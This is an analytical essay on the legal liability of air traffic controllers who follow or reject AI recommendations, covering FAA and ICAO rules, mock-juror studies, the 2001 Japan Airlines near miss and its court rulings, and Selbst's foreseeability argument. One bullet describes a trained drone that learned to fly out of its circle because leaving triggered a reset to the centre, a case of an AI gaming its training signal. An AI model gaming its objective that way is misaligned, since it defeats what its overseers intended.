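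Experts tell the court what a careful controller would have done. In American malpractice trials, each side hires its own. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, explain that German courts instead appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion is often decisive. When an AI tool is new, it is hard to find an expert who has used it. A retired controller who spent thirty years with radar and conflict alerts may overestimate how easily a colleague could have spotted the error. Replaying the traffic in a simulator for ten working controllers who do not know the outcome would be more informative. If eight of them accept the turn the AI recommended, the claimant has a weak case on breach.

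### What the present rules say about decision-support tools

American en route controllers already use a planning tool called EDST (En Route Decision Support Tool). It predicts each aircraft's path from its flight plan, forecast winds, performance and tracking data, and displays an alert if two paths conflict. *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools* of the FAA's manual requires controllers to scan actively for these alerts, evaluate each one, and take appropriate action "as early as practical", in line with their other priorities. If those priorities permit, controllers must also test possible solutions by entering a change of route or altitude as a "trial plan", which the software checks for conflicts.

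An AI tool that recommends turns reverses these roles, because the software proposes the solution and the controller checks it. The FAA's rules for EDST do not cover that, but lawyers could argue from them by analogy. The rules prohibit controllers from using a predicted position in place of the radar position. Accepting a turn because the predicted picture looked clear, while the radar display showed a conflict, would be similar to breaking that rule. The rules also let controllers keep using EDST when wind forecasts are missing, "with appropriate recognition" that its output may be affected. The FAA thus expects controllers who use a degraded tool to allow for the degradation.

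A controller may need to know a lot about how EDST works. According to a note in the FAA's *Section 1. ERAM*, its predictions may include clearances that nobody has yet given to the aircraft. Suppose EDST predicts no conflict between an airliner and an aircraft ahead at the same altitude because the prediction includes a descent by the airliner. If the controller has not yet told the airliner to descend, the two aircraft may still be converging.

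In *Chapter 2. General Control* of the manual, the FAA also tells controllers to give first priority to separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts. They should prefer automated procedures to manual ones only "when workload, communications, and equipment capabilities permit", a condition that does not apply to the priority of separation.

European practice distinguishes safety nets from controller tools. *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)*, a reference article, classes the short-term conflict alert as a safety net, because its only purpose is safety, and medium-term conflict detection, which helps controllers plan, as a controller tool. Under the air traffic procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which European states broadly follow, a controller who receives a short-term alert must assess the situation without delay and act if necessary. Service providers'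 own procedures largely determine how controllers use planning tools. An AI tool that recommends turns would normally be a planning tool, but if its recommendation appears 30 seconds before a loss of separation, the controller has to use it as a safety net, even though it may not have been designed for that.

### Advisory, expected and mandatory tools

*ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), by the controllers' federation IFATCA, asks whether a given tool is mandatory or only recommended, and what liability controllers face if they decline to use it. The answers affect what counts as reasonable.

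If a tool is purely advisory, no rule requires a controller to follow it. A controller who accepts a wrong turn it recommends therefore has to show that, given the traffic, the turn looked safe and a competent colleague would have thought so too. A controller who ignores the tool needs only a sound plan of their own.

If the service provider expects controllers to follow the tool unless they have a reason not to, accepting its recommendations becomes normal practice, and a controller who overrides one has more to explain. This expectation need not be in writing. If the manual calls the tool advisory but supervisors question everyone who accepts fewer than 80 per cent of its recommendations, controllers will soon treat acceptance as the rule. Their lawyers can call the supervisors as witnesses to prove the expectation.

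If the tool is mandatory, a controller who passes on a wrong recommendation has a strong defence as long as the error was not visible, and the claimant will turn to whoever made the tool mandatory. Controllers already have to pass on some route changes that appear in EDST as "embedded route text", which the first sector to display them must normally issue before handing the aircraft over. But separation still comes first, so an order to use a tool does not excuse a controller who turns an aircraft towards another one they can see.

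IFATCA wants controllers to be free not to use an AI tool until the question of liability is settled. This would protect controllers who distrust the tool, but it could harm those who use it, because a claimant could argue that they chose to rely on it.

### Who answers for the decision

Many professionals believe that whoever makes the final decision is responsible for it. *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology*, a medical review, says that radiologists are responsible for their interpretations whether or not they rely on AI. The best argument for applying this view to controllers is that pilots rely on them. A pilot turns when a controller says to, without seeing the tool or knowing whether it recommended the turn. Eurocontrol and DFS recall that ICAO's Legal Committee noted in 1964 that responsibility is inherent in any service on which another person relies. A controller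 may also have information the software lacks, for example that a pilot sounded confused a minute ago. And if accepting a recommendation were an excuse in itself, a controller who checked it carefully would be no better protected than one who clicked "accept" without looking.

IFATCA's policy is that a controller's responsibility should be "proportionally decreased in accordance with the level of automation" and with the controller's ability to intervene. The case for this is that blame should depend on how much control a person had, and controllers have little control over the design, since IFATCA complains that developers often involve them only at the simulator stage. The people who build, buy and approve the tool can prevent the next error, but they have less reason to do so if the controller takes the blame every time. Under the policy, people are still responsible for failures. *Joint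 Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (IFATCA, 2024) argues that people build and use technology, so all failure is human failure, and the task is to apportion responsibility between humans.

The two positions are harder to reconcile than IFATCA acknowledges. In the same policy, IFATCA demands that AI only support controllers and never replace their decisions. Controllers who insist on making the final decision will find it difficult to disclaim responsibility for it afterwards. The word "proportionally" is also a problem, because a court cannot find a controller 40 per cent in breach. The controller either met the standard of care or did not, and percentages apply only when the court divides the damages. IFATCA accepts that the state and its legal system will ultimately decide who is responsible.

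Suppose a tool recommends a turn 25 seconds before the last moment at which the turn would still work. Giving the instruction and hearing the readback takes about 10 seconds, which leaves 15 to decide. Six aircraft are near the new track, and checking each takes 5 seconds, so a full check would take 30. The controller can refuse the recommendation but does not have time to check it fully.

Having the final decision is a weak reason to hold the controller responsible for the turn here, because the controller has no time to apply any extra knowledge, and refusing the turn would be as much of a gamble as accepting it. IFATCA's policy gives reasons both for and against full responsibility. The tool only recommends, so the level of automation is low, which suggests full responsibility. But the controller, though formally free to refuse the turn, has little practical ability to intervene, which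 suggests less. The practical ability should count for more than the formal right, because the controller cannot tell when to refuse.

Ordinary negligence law can deal with this case without adopting either position. English and American courts make allowances for people who must act in an emergency they did not create. In 15 seconds, a reasonable controller could check the three aircraft closest to the new track and then accept the turn, or use another solution they already had in mind. The controller was probably negligent if the turn leads to a conflict with the nearest aircraft, but probably not if the conflict is with the sixth, which only a full check would have revealed.

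The allowance would not help a controller who left the recommendation on the screen for two minutes before looking at it. If the tool routinely shows recommendations too late for anyone to check, the mistake was putting it into service that way.

### Overriding a recommendation

A controller who rejects a recommendation also risks liability. IFATCA imagines a controller who is convinced that a recommendation is wrong, is free to disregard it, and does so, but then loses separation. It expects that in practice this controller would almost certainly be held liable.

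That fear is plausible. The claimant's expert would otherwise have to work out what a careful controller would have done, but with the tool, the recordings may already contain a time-stamped alternative. Suppose a controller rejects a recommended right turn and instead tells the aircraft to descend, and it then passes too close to a third aircraft. A simulation later shows that the turn would have kept all the aircraft 6 nautical miles apart.

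The simulation helps to prove that the override caused the loss of separation, but not that the override was careless. If the turn led towards what looked like a thunderstorm, rejecting it may have been reasonable even if the storm turned out to be harmless. If the simulation shows that the turn would have failed too, the claimant can still criticise the descent, but not the refusal to turn. A controller who tells a colleague at the time "that turn goes into the weather" leaves useful evidence on the recording.

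If controllers believe that overriding the AI is riskier for them than following it, they may follow recommendations they doubt. Radiologists face a similar incentive. Grayson Baird of Brown University, quoted in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, says they are under pressure not to disagree with AI because if they do and are wrong, it will be used against them.

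### Experiments with mock jurors

Researchers have tested whether people blame professionals more for rejecting AI advice, mostly in studies about doctors. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a non-standard one (4,500 mg), and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. After excluding people who failed comprehension checks and a few others, the researchers analysed 1,356 answers.

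Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The table gives the average ratings, and a higher number means participants thought the decision more reasonable.

| AI advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
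| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The doctor who rejected standard advice got the lowest rating in every group, but that doctor also gave five times the standard dose, so the rating reflects both the dose and the disagreement with the AI. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose is more informative. Among Americans in 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 when following the AI's advice and 4.55 when going against it, a difference of 1.22 points. The difference was the same for the non-standard dose.

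By 2023, the AI's support raised Americans' ratings by only 0.42 points for either dose. The effect was in the same direction as the earlier result but smaller, although Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the advantage of following AI would grow as AI became more common. In Germany, the public gave the AI's support almost no weight when the dose was non-standard.

The advice was wrong for the patient in both versions where the doctor accepted it. American participants nevertheless rated these two decisions as the most reasonable. These versions are the closest parallel to a controller who follows a wrong recommendation.

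A study in the journal *NEJM AI* used a missed diagnosis instead. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people judged lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five conditions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether the participants learned its error rate. In the brain bleed case:

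- **No AI:** just over 56 per cent sided with the patient.
- **AI also missed the bleed:** 50 per cent did.
- **AI found the bleed:** nearly 75 per cent did.
- **AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its "all clear" was wrong:** about a third did.

The radiologist fared only slightly better when the AI made the same mistake, and the difference between 56 and 50 per cent could easily be chance, since each condition had at most about 270 people. Being wrong when the AI was right hurt the radiologist's case a lot. Information about errors also mattered, so a controller's lawyer would want the tool's error rate. But that rate could count against a controller who followed a wrong recommendation, since someone who knows that one recommendation in fifty is unsafe has more reason to check.

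The same research group then tested whether the order of work matters. In a study of 282 mock jurors, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the AI correctly flagged a brain scan but the radiologist missed the bleed. Penn State reports that nearly 75 per cent found a breach of duty if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI's result, compared with 53 per cent if the radiologist had also read it beforehand. A controller who forms a plan before looking at the recommendation might also be less likely to be found in breach, but needs time to form that plan.

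None of these results can predict a verdict about a controller. Judges decide claims against the FAA without a jury, so mock jurors are more relevant to claims against the private contractors that run some American towers, or to an English manslaughter trial. The German doctors are the better comparison for countries where court-appointed experts have the most influence. They were the most lenient group, and expert controllers might be similarly lenient towards a colleague. But the separation minimum gives an expert controller a clear limit to measure against, and drug dosing has no equivalent.

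The doctor in the cancer story was also not under time pressure, which Tacconelli and colleagues acknowledge could change people's judgements. Time pressure might excuse a controller who followed the tool, but it might equally excuse one who rejected it and fell back on a familiar manoeuvre. The participants read short texts, heard no rival experts and did not deliberate. The experiments still make IFATCA's fear more credible, because people tended to be harder on professionals who went against AI advice. They do not show how large that effect would be for a controller.

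They are also a poor guide to what a controller should do. Alexander Stremitzer, who worked on both cancer studies, told Relias Media that doctors who strongly believe the AI is wrong should still not follow it, because they could prevent harm (*Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*). Likewise, a controller should reject a recommended turn if they strongly suspect it is unsafe.

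### A rule that settles the matter in advance

Aviation already has a rule for conflicts between a machine's instructions and a controller's. Under ICAO's procedures, pilots follow a TCAS resolution advisory even if the controller has told them something else. ICAO clarified the rule after the Überlingen collision, in which one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

The rule also covers the controller, who must not try to change the aircraft's flight path after a pilot reports a resolution advisory until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. According to *ACAS*, a guidance document for controllers, the controller also "ceases to be responsible for providing separation" between that aircraft and any others directly affected by its manoeuvre. This responsibility ends when the pilot reports the advisory or the aircraft leaves its clearance to comply with it, and resumes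 once the crew has reported that the aircraft is back on its clearance or has acknowledged a new one.

The FAA has a similar rule, which takes effect when the aircraft begins its manoeuvre. It can end when the crew reports that the manoeuvre is complete and the controller sees that separation has returned. Until then, the controller still has to provide traffic information and safety alerts, and must not assume that nearby aircraft are also responding to TCAS. A controller who stayed silent while a third aircraft flew into the area could therefore still be negligent.

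Eurocontrol and DFS conclude that "responsibility" has a legal meaning here and does not merely divide up the work. They reason that the controller cannot be liable for separation while the pilot is relying on TCAS instead. They also note that an aircraft climbing to avoid one conflict may create another with an aircraft above it, and that the ICAO wording does not make clear whether the controller is still responsible for that other aircraft before it receives its own advisory. They would limit the exemption to aircraft that have received an advisory, because otherwise several aircraft could be left with neither the controller nor TCAS keeping them separated.

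A service provider could not simply copy this rule for AI recommendations. TCAS instructs pilots directly, but they receive an AI recommendation only as an instruction from the controller. They are still relying on the controller, so the reason for suspending the controller's responsibility does not apply. A narrower rule could work, for example one requiring controllers to issue any turn the tool recommends with less than 30 seconds left unless they can see a conflict. The service provider would accept responsibility for conflicts the controllers had no time to find. It would first need good evidence that the tool's late recommendations are safer than the controllers' own decisions under the same pressure.

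## What the controller knew about the system

A careful controller guards against foreseeable harm, meaning harm of a kind they could have anticipated their conduct might cause. What they can foresee depends partly on what they know about their equipment. A controller who knows that a tool misjudges how fast heavy aircraft climb can foresee trouble in a recommendation that looks harmless to a colleague who doesn't know this.

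In 2010 Japan's Supreme Court had to decide how much two controllers could foresee from a general knowledge of TCAS. The case did not involve AI, but the judges disagreed about how well someone must understand a device before a court can expect them to predict what it will do. The same question will come up with AI tools.

### The near miss of 31 January 2001

Japan Airlines flight 907, a Boeing 747 carrying 427 people, was climbing out of Tokyo towards Naha. Flight 958, a DC-10 carrying 250 people, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Pusan in South Korea to Tokyo's other airport, Narita. A trainee controller was handling both flights while a supervisor watched. The trainee was already qualified for another sector and had been learning this one for four months. According to the 2002 report of Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission, he rated his own proficiency at about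 four out of ten.

Both controllers had forgotten about flight 958. When it first called, the trainee was busy with an American Airlines aircraft and had just been talking to flight 952, which had a similar number. He sent and received ten radio messages in about a minute. When the traffic eased, the supervisor explained his earlier work to him, and neither checked the whole screen again.

The conflict alert normally appeared three minutes before a loss of separation. This time it came about two and a half minutes late, because the software had not allowed for a left turn in flight 907's flight plan. The minimum separation at that altitude was then 5 nautical miles horizontally or 2,000 feet vertically, and the commission thought it was already very difficult to preserve when the alert appeared. The best remaining solution was to send flight 958 down, since it was flying level and could start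 descending sooner than a climbing aircraft. The trainee intended to do that but said the wrong flight number.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:54:15 | The conflict alert appears on the controllers' screen |
| 15:54:27 | The trainee, meaning flight 958, begins telling flight 907 to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 15:54:33 | Flight 907 reads the instruction back with its own number, and neither controller notices |
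| 15:54:34 | TCAS orders flight 958 to descend, and its crew obeys |
| 15:54:35 | TCAS orders flight 907 to climb, but its captain continues to descend |
| 15:55:06 | The captain of flight 907 dives steeply to avoid a collision |
| 15:55:11 | Flight 907 passes underneath flight 958 |

The trainee saw that flight 958 was not descending and twice told it to turn, but got no reply. The controllers then told flight 957 to descend, but there was no such flight.

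The dive threw passengers, cabin crew and serving carts against the ceiling of the 747. The commission counted 100 people injured, nine of them seriously, while the courts counted 57. The Supreme Court put the distance between the aircraft at about 10 metres. In *日本航空機ニアミス事故と刑事司法*, an article on the near miss and criminal justice, Suzuki (鈴木, 2012) traces this figure to the captain's report and notes that the recorded altitudes suggest about 60 metres.

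The captain gave several reasons for not following TCAS. He could see the other aircraft and had already reduced power to descend. He feared that the 747 would stall if he tried to climb in the thin air, he assumed that the controller had a plan, and he did not know whether flight 958 had TCAS. The 747 could have climbed safely, but crews had not received enough information about its performance to know that. Japan also had no rule on whether a resolution advisory took priority over a controller's instruction. FlightGlobal reported that Japan has since adopted the international rule, which gives the advisory priority.

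### The acquittal and the two convictions

Prosecutors charged both controllers with professional negligence causing injury. There was little dispute that they knew in outline how TCAS works and that both types of aircraft carried it. Their consoles did not display resolution advisories, and they learned about the two in this case only after the near miss.

When the trainee finished speaking, at least three outcomes were possible. If flight 958 had stayed level while flight 907 descended, the aircraft would have passed about 1,000 feet apart. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended. The dangerous outcome was that one crew would obey the controller and the other would obey TCAS.

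The Tokyo District Court acquitted both controllers on 20 March 2006. As Suzuki recounts, the judges held that breaking the separation rules is not automatically a breach of the duty of care in criminal law. They concluded that if both crews had followed the controllers, the resulting separation of 1,000 feet would have been safe. Three captains had testified that they would not feel in danger at that distance, and Japan had reduced the minimum at those altitudes to 1,000 feet in September 2005. The judges also held that nobody expects controllers to plan around resolution advisories, which TCAS issues independently of them, and that the captain of flight 907 should in principle have obeyed the one he received.

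The Tokyo High Court reversed the acquittal on 11 April 2008. It gave the trainee a suspended sentence of 12 months and the supervisor one of 18 months. It found it unrealistic to suppose that flight 958 would have stayed level in such an emergency, and reasoned as follows:

1. The controllers knew that the aircraft carried TCAS and were converging, so they could expect resolution advisories at any moment.
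2. The correct instruction was for flight 958 to descend. A resolution advisory would normally agree with a correct instruction, so TCAS would also tell flight 958 to descend.
3. TCAS would therefore tell flight 907 to climb, although the trainee had told it to descend.
4. The controllers had no firm grounds for trusting that the crew of flight 907 would obey TCAS and not them.

On this view the controllers did not have to foresee every detail, only the basic course of events.

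The Supreme Court of Japan dismissed the controllers' appeals on 26 October 2010 by four votes to one. The majority held that, given what the controllers knew about TCAS, they could foresee that it would instruct flight 958 to descend, that both aircraft would go down together, and that an evasive manoeuvre would injure passengers. The lack of a priority rule and the captain's lack of information about his aircraft meant only that the controllers were not solely responsible. In a concurring opinion, Justice Miyakawa added that TCAS orders sensible manoeuvres, which made them easy to predict. He did not accept the trainee's status as an excuse.

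Justice Sakurai wrote in dissent that controllers who knew TCAS only in outline, and had no display of its advisories, could not concretely foresee when it would issue an advisory or what the advisory would be. Even if they could foresee this to some extent, she reasoned, they would still find it unexpected and abnormal for a captain to descend when TCAS had told him to climb, because TCAS sends two aircraft in opposite directions, so disobeying it is extremely dangerous.

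Sakurai's objection about timing and content probably requires too much foresight. People can foresee that a car may skid on ice without knowing at which bend. With flight 907 climbing and flight 958 level at almost the same altitude, the natural guess was that TCAS would send the climbing aircraft up and the other one down. Her point about disobedience is stronger, because someone who knows why TCAS gives opposite orders also has reason to expect crews to obey them. The High Court gave the best reply, which is that pilots normally follow controllers' instructions and no rule required them to follow TCAS instead when the two conflicted. The conviction therefore depended on the absence of such a rule as well as on the controllers' knowledge. Now that the rule exists, a controller could more reasonably expect a crew to follow TCAS.

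Neither controller realised that the instruction had gone to the wrong aircraft. This did not help them, because foreseeability concerns what a person could have anticipated, whether or not they did. They knew from the alert that the aircraft were converging, and the majority held that they could therefore have recognised how dangerous a misdirected instruction would be. A controller who passes on a wrong AI recommendation usually doesn't realise it is wrong either, and a court could apply the same reasoning.

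The controllers' knowledge of TCAS also weakened their legal position. Without that knowledge, the prosecution would have had to show that passing 1,000 feet apart was dangerous, a claim the District Court had already rejected. Courts also consider what a controller should have known. Otherwise, the safest course for a controller would be to learn as little as possible about the equipment.

### Did the courts misunderstand TCAS?

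Six days after the High Court's judgment, a Japanese aviation safety council, 航空安全推進連絡会議, objected in a statement, *ニアミス事故控訴審判決に対する見解と今後の活動* (2008). According to the council, the High Court had reasoned that pilots cannot foresee a resolution advisory but controllers can, because controllers know the flight plans and the surrounding traffic. The council said no expert anywhere could understand this reasoning. It also rejected the idea that TCAS normally agrees with a controller's correct instruction. TCAS calculates its orders from signals exchanged between aircraft, entirely independently of air traffic control, so aviation needed a rule for conflicts between the two.

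The council is right that TCAS has no information about what the controller intends, and a controller may have good reasons for choosing a different manoeuvre. But the High Court only needed a prediction for two particular aircraft, and its prediction was a natural one. The flaw is in the general principle the court used to reach it.

The council also accused the judges of reasoning backwards from the outcome. It pointed out that sending flight 958 down would also have broken the separation minimum, but the court did not regard that as negligent. The court never said how far below the minimum an instruction has to bring two aircraft before it becomes a crime. Suzuki adds that if the controllers had been asleep, both crews would presumably have obeyed TCAS and passed each other safely.

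IFATCA condemned the Supreme Court's decision as contrary to just culture, according to FlightGlobal. *Air traffic controllers guilty verdicts final* (The Japan Times, 2010) reported that both controllers lost their jobs. A Japan Times editorial warned that controllers who fear prosecution may not tell investigators everything they know. The ruling gives them a particular reason to say little about how well they understand their equipment, because the majority based its finding of foreseeability on that understanding.

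### Why the precedent is limited

In the Japanese case the human made the mistake and the machine was right. The positions are reversed when a controller follows a wrong recommendation, and the majority's reasoning does not simply carry over. The judges could infer what TCAS was about to do from how it normally operates, but that kind of knowledge does not reveal when a tool is about to fail. If anything, a controller who knows that a tool has given good advice for months has a reason to expect more of it.

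The knowledge that counts against a controller in such a case is knowledge of the tool's failures, such as which data it lacks and in which situations it has gone wrong before. A prosecutor relying on the Japanese decision would have to show that the controller knew, or should have known, about such failures.

In another respect, an AI case could be harder on the controller. Sakurai relied partly on the fact that the consoles did not show the resolution advisories. An AI recommendation does appear on the screen, and the controller has to decide whether to accept it. Knowing more about the AI tool might well lead a controller to reject a recommendation, whereas knowing more about TCAS would not have prevented the trainee's slip of the tongue.

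### Selbst's argument that users cannot foresee AI errors

In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, the law professor Selbst (2020) argues that negligence law is poorly suited to AI that advises people. Someone is negligent only if more care would have prevented the harm, and with many AI tools more care would not help.

Selbst distinguishes between tools that do what people can already do and tools that find patterns people cannot see. If a car's vision system fails to recognise a bus, anyone watching can tell. But if a medical tool recommends an unusual treatment because of a pattern in thousands of patients' records, the doctor has no principled basis for contradicting it. A doctor who could reliably second-guess the tool would have much less use for it. Selbst concludes that if it was reasonable to adopt the tool, it cannot be negligent to miss an error that no human could detect. Holding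 the user liable anyway would be strict liability, which is liability without fault.

Courts ask whether the defendant could foresee this kind of harm to this kind of victim. A wrong diagnosis is an obvious risk of a diagnostic tool, just as a collision is an obvious risk of a wrong instruction to aircraft, and Selbst does not say that the harm is unforeseeable in this usual legal sense. But the user cannot tell the one bad recommendation from all the good ones. Selbst thinks that this amounts in practice to a new type of unforeseeable harm, and he regards the consequence as a serious problem: AI may reduce the number of injuries, but the people it does injure will regularly lose their claims. He suggests that the law should at least require AI tools to be transparent and interpretable, so people can understand how they reach their results.

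He recognises three exceptions:

- **The output is obviously wrong.** Researchers trained a drone to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, they switched it off and put it back in the middle, so it learned to fly out. If the software had instead advised a human operator to fly out of the circle, the operator should have ignored the advice.
- **The tool reveals its reasoning.** A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk, probably because hospitals had treated such patients quickly. Its developers had made the model interpretable, so a doctor could see the link and recognise that it made no medical sense. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, the doctor would not have known what to think.
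- **Users learn its weaknesses.** Staff in the Duke hospital system developed new expertise and intuitions about an AI tool that detects sepsis after working with it for some time.

Selbst's argument is weaker for air traffic recommendations that the controller can check. People already keep aircraft apart themselves, and a controller with enough time can often see whether a proposed turn leads towards another aircraft. The argument is stronger if the recommendation depends on something the controller cannot observe, such as the tool's estimate of how fast an aircraft will climb.

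### Replies to Selbst

In *AI Tort Liability*, MacKenzie (2025), a retired American judge, considers the principles that courts have applied for more than a century fully capable of dealing with harm from AI. Lior (2024), however, points out in *Holding AI Accountable* that companies often claim they cannot know how their algorithm reached a harmful recommendation. Abungu (2026) argues in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that developers of autonomous AI agents should not escape liability just because the path from their system to the injury was new or obscure. In Abungu's view, courts should use clear categories to decide whether a duty exists, and examine the detailed facts when deciding breach and proximate cause.

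This argument is persuasive when applied to developers, who design the system and can test it, but less so for a controller, who can do neither. A controller's case would normally depend on whether the controller breached the duty of care, and Abungu also wants courts to look closely at the facts on that question.

Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, lists questions courts could ask, including whether unpredictable behaviour could cause serious harm in the particular use and whether a human can override the system. In air traffic control the answer to both is normally yes, which supports a duty to check recommendations when there is time.

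The disagreement shrinks if one separates the chance that a tool will fail at some point from the chance that it is failing now. Suppose one recommendation in 2,000 is unsafe. A controller who receives 40 recommendations per shift and works 200 shifts a year will see 8,000 recommendations, about four of them unsafe. The controller can foresee a few unsafe recommendations each year but cannot know whether the next one will be unsafe.

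This general knowledge is enough to justify a quick routine check. At five seconds per recommendation, checking all 8,000 would take about 11 hours a year. American judges sometimes weigh the burden of a precaution against the probability and size of the loss it could prevent, and 11 hours is not much compared with even a small chance of preventing a collision. The real burden is greater, because the controller is not watching other aircraft during each check. So "I could not have known that this one was wrong" is a poor excuse for a controller who did not look at all. If the controller did look and the error was one that a routine check would not reveal, the excuse is good and Selbst's argument holds.

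A service provider can also change what its controllers can foresee. Selbst doubts that users will learn where AI tools tend to fail, because companies keep such information secret and tools trained on different local data behave differently. But the service provider could record every recommendation and what happened afterwards. If it found that most unsafe recommendations involved heavy aircraft and told its controllers, they could foresee much more than before. An update to the model may then make that information out of date.

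### Four cases

Suppose a tool assumes that every aircraft climbs at the typical rate for its type. One aircraft is at 30,000 feet and in three minutes will cross the path of another flying level at 33,000 feet. The tool assumes a climb of 2,000 feet per minute, predicts that the first aircraft will be 3,000 feet above the second by then, and recommends a climb to 36,000 feet. The controller accepts the recommendation. But the first aircraft is unusually heavy and climbs at only 1,000 feet per minute, so after three minutes it is at 33,000 feet, the same altitude as the other aircraft.

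The result depends on whether the service provider had taught the controller about the assumption and whether there was a visible warning. In the cases with a warning, the aircraft is already climbing under an earlier clearance, and its label on the screen shows its slow rate of climb. In the cases without a warning, the aircraft is flying level and nothing on the screen indicates its weight.

| | Slow climb visible on the screen | No visible warning |
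|---|---|---|
| **Taught about the assumption** | Probably negligent | Depends on whether a practical precaution was available |
| **Not taught about it** | Often negligent | Probably not negligent |

If the controller had been taught what could go wrong and the label displayed a figure showing that it was going wrong, it is hard to see a defence unless there was no time to look at the label.

Suppose the controller had been taught about the weakness but saw nothing to suggest that it affected this aircraft. The judges in the Japanese case might have disagreed again here. The majority could say that anyone who knows about the assumption can foresee that a heavy aircraft will climb more slowly than the tool predicts, while Sakurai would probably want something more concrete. A useful test is whether a reasonable controller could have done anything about it. The controller could have asked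 the pilot whether the aircraft would be above 34,000 feet within three minutes, and the pilot would have said no. If the training recommended asking that whenever two paths cross closely, not asking was probably negligent. If the controller was taught only that the tool sometimes misjudges climbs, the controller could have done little with that, since nobody can question every pilot about every climb.

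If a controller was not taught about the tool but could see a warning, ignorance of the tool is a weak excuse when any qualified controller would have understood that warning. For example, any qualified controller can work out that an aircraft climbing at 1,000 feet per minute will reach the altitude of another aircraft 3,000 feet above it in three minutes. Ignorance is a much better excuse if only someone with training could have understood the warning. The tool might, for instance, mark the recommendation with a small "D" to indicate that it used default performance data. If nobody had explained the "D", the controller could see the warning but not understand it.

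If the controller had not been taught about the assumption behind the recommendation and no warning was visible, the controller had no reason to doubt the recommendation and probably was not negligent. A claimant would do better to ask why the service provider did not explain the assumption, or why the manufacturer did not reveal it.

A controller who never had the training may still know about an error from seeing the tool make it twice in the past month. English and American courts expect people who know more than usual about a risk to act on that knowledge, so they would probably judge this controller as if the training had taken place. A controller who attended the training and forgot it cannot rely on having forgotten, because the court will ask what a reasonable controller with that training would have remembered.

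There are also limits to what a controller should have known. A controller would be expected to know what is in a notice that everyone in the unit has to read before starting a shift, but would hardly be expected to know about a remark deep in a technical manual that the service provider never passed on. If the service provider had wrongly told its controllers that the tool uses each aircraft's actual weight, a controller who believed this would have a strong defence as long as nothing on the screen contradicted it.

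### Establishing the mental model afterwards

A controller's mental model is not directly observable, so investigators have to infer it from several kinds of evidence, each of which can mislead.

**Interviews.** Only the controller can say what they were thinking, but memory is unreliable. The trainee in the Japanese case told investigators that he had cleared flight 907 to climb because the American Airlines aircraft had started to descend. The commission found that the American Airlines aircraft was still at 39,000 feet then and that nobody had yet told it to descend. The trainee may have sincerely remembered events in an order that made sense rather than the order in which they happened. Before playing the recording, interviewers should therefore ask controllers what they expected the aircraft to do. Open questions such as "What did you think the tool was taking into account?" are also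 more useful than "Did you know that it ignores weight?", which reveals the answer.

**Recordings.** The times of radio calls can show what a controller had noticed. In the Japanese case, the trainee started a call to flight 907 seven seconds after the conflict alert appeared, but broke it off. The commission estimated that he needed four or five seconds to understand the situation and choose a solution, so he must have noticed the alert within two or three seconds. Three seconds before the call, the altitude on flight 907's label had changed from 36,700 to 36,900 feet. The commission concluded that he had probably meant to send flight 907 down at first, and changed his mind when he saw that it was still climbing. That would explain why he used its number by mistake a few seconds later. This explanation is plausible, but the recordings alone cannot prove it.

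Investigators need to know what the controller could see. The commission noted that the lines connecting the two aircraft to their labels had crossed on the trainee's screen, which may have made the labels harder to tell apart. The TCAS alert on flight 907 was audible behind the pilot's readback, and the supervisor remembered hearing something like an alarm, but the commission thought neither controller could have recognised it as a resolution advisory. For an AI tool, the service provider should keep the recommendation, any explanation or warning that appeared with it, and the version of the software. Otherwise a later update may make it impossible to reproduce what the controller saw.

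In the training records, a signature on an attendance list proves only that the controller attended. The slides show what the instructor covered, but test answers are better evidence of what the controller understood. If the tool does not use each aircraft's actual weight, but the controller answered "true" to "The tool takes each aircraft's actual weight into account" and nobody corrected the answer, the test is written evidence of an honest mistake. Investigators should also check whether the training covered the version of the tool in use on the day of the incident.

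A controller's past use of the tool can be evidence of what they knew about it. Suppose the logs show that, in the month before the occurrence, a controller rejected nine of the tool's twelve climb recommendations for heavy long-haul aircraft but accepted nearly all its others. The controller almost certainly knew that the tool was unreliable for heavy aircraft, whatever is in the training records. If the controller had accepted all twelve, the logs would be harder to interpret, because the controller may not have known about the weakness or may have checked each climb and found it safe.

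Hindsight can distort all of this evidence. Psychological experiments since the 1970s have shown that people who know how something ended overestimate how predictable it was. Once everyone knows that a heavy aircraft climbed too slowly, a line about typical climb rates on slide 47 looks like a clear warning, although on the day of the course it was one of two hundred lines. Selbst similarly argues that, because infinitely many situations are possible, it would be unreasonable to declare after a crash that the manufacturer of a self-driving car should have anticipated the one that led to it. Controllers who have since learned about the tool's weakness may also sincerely say "I knew it did that", and so give false evidence against themselves.

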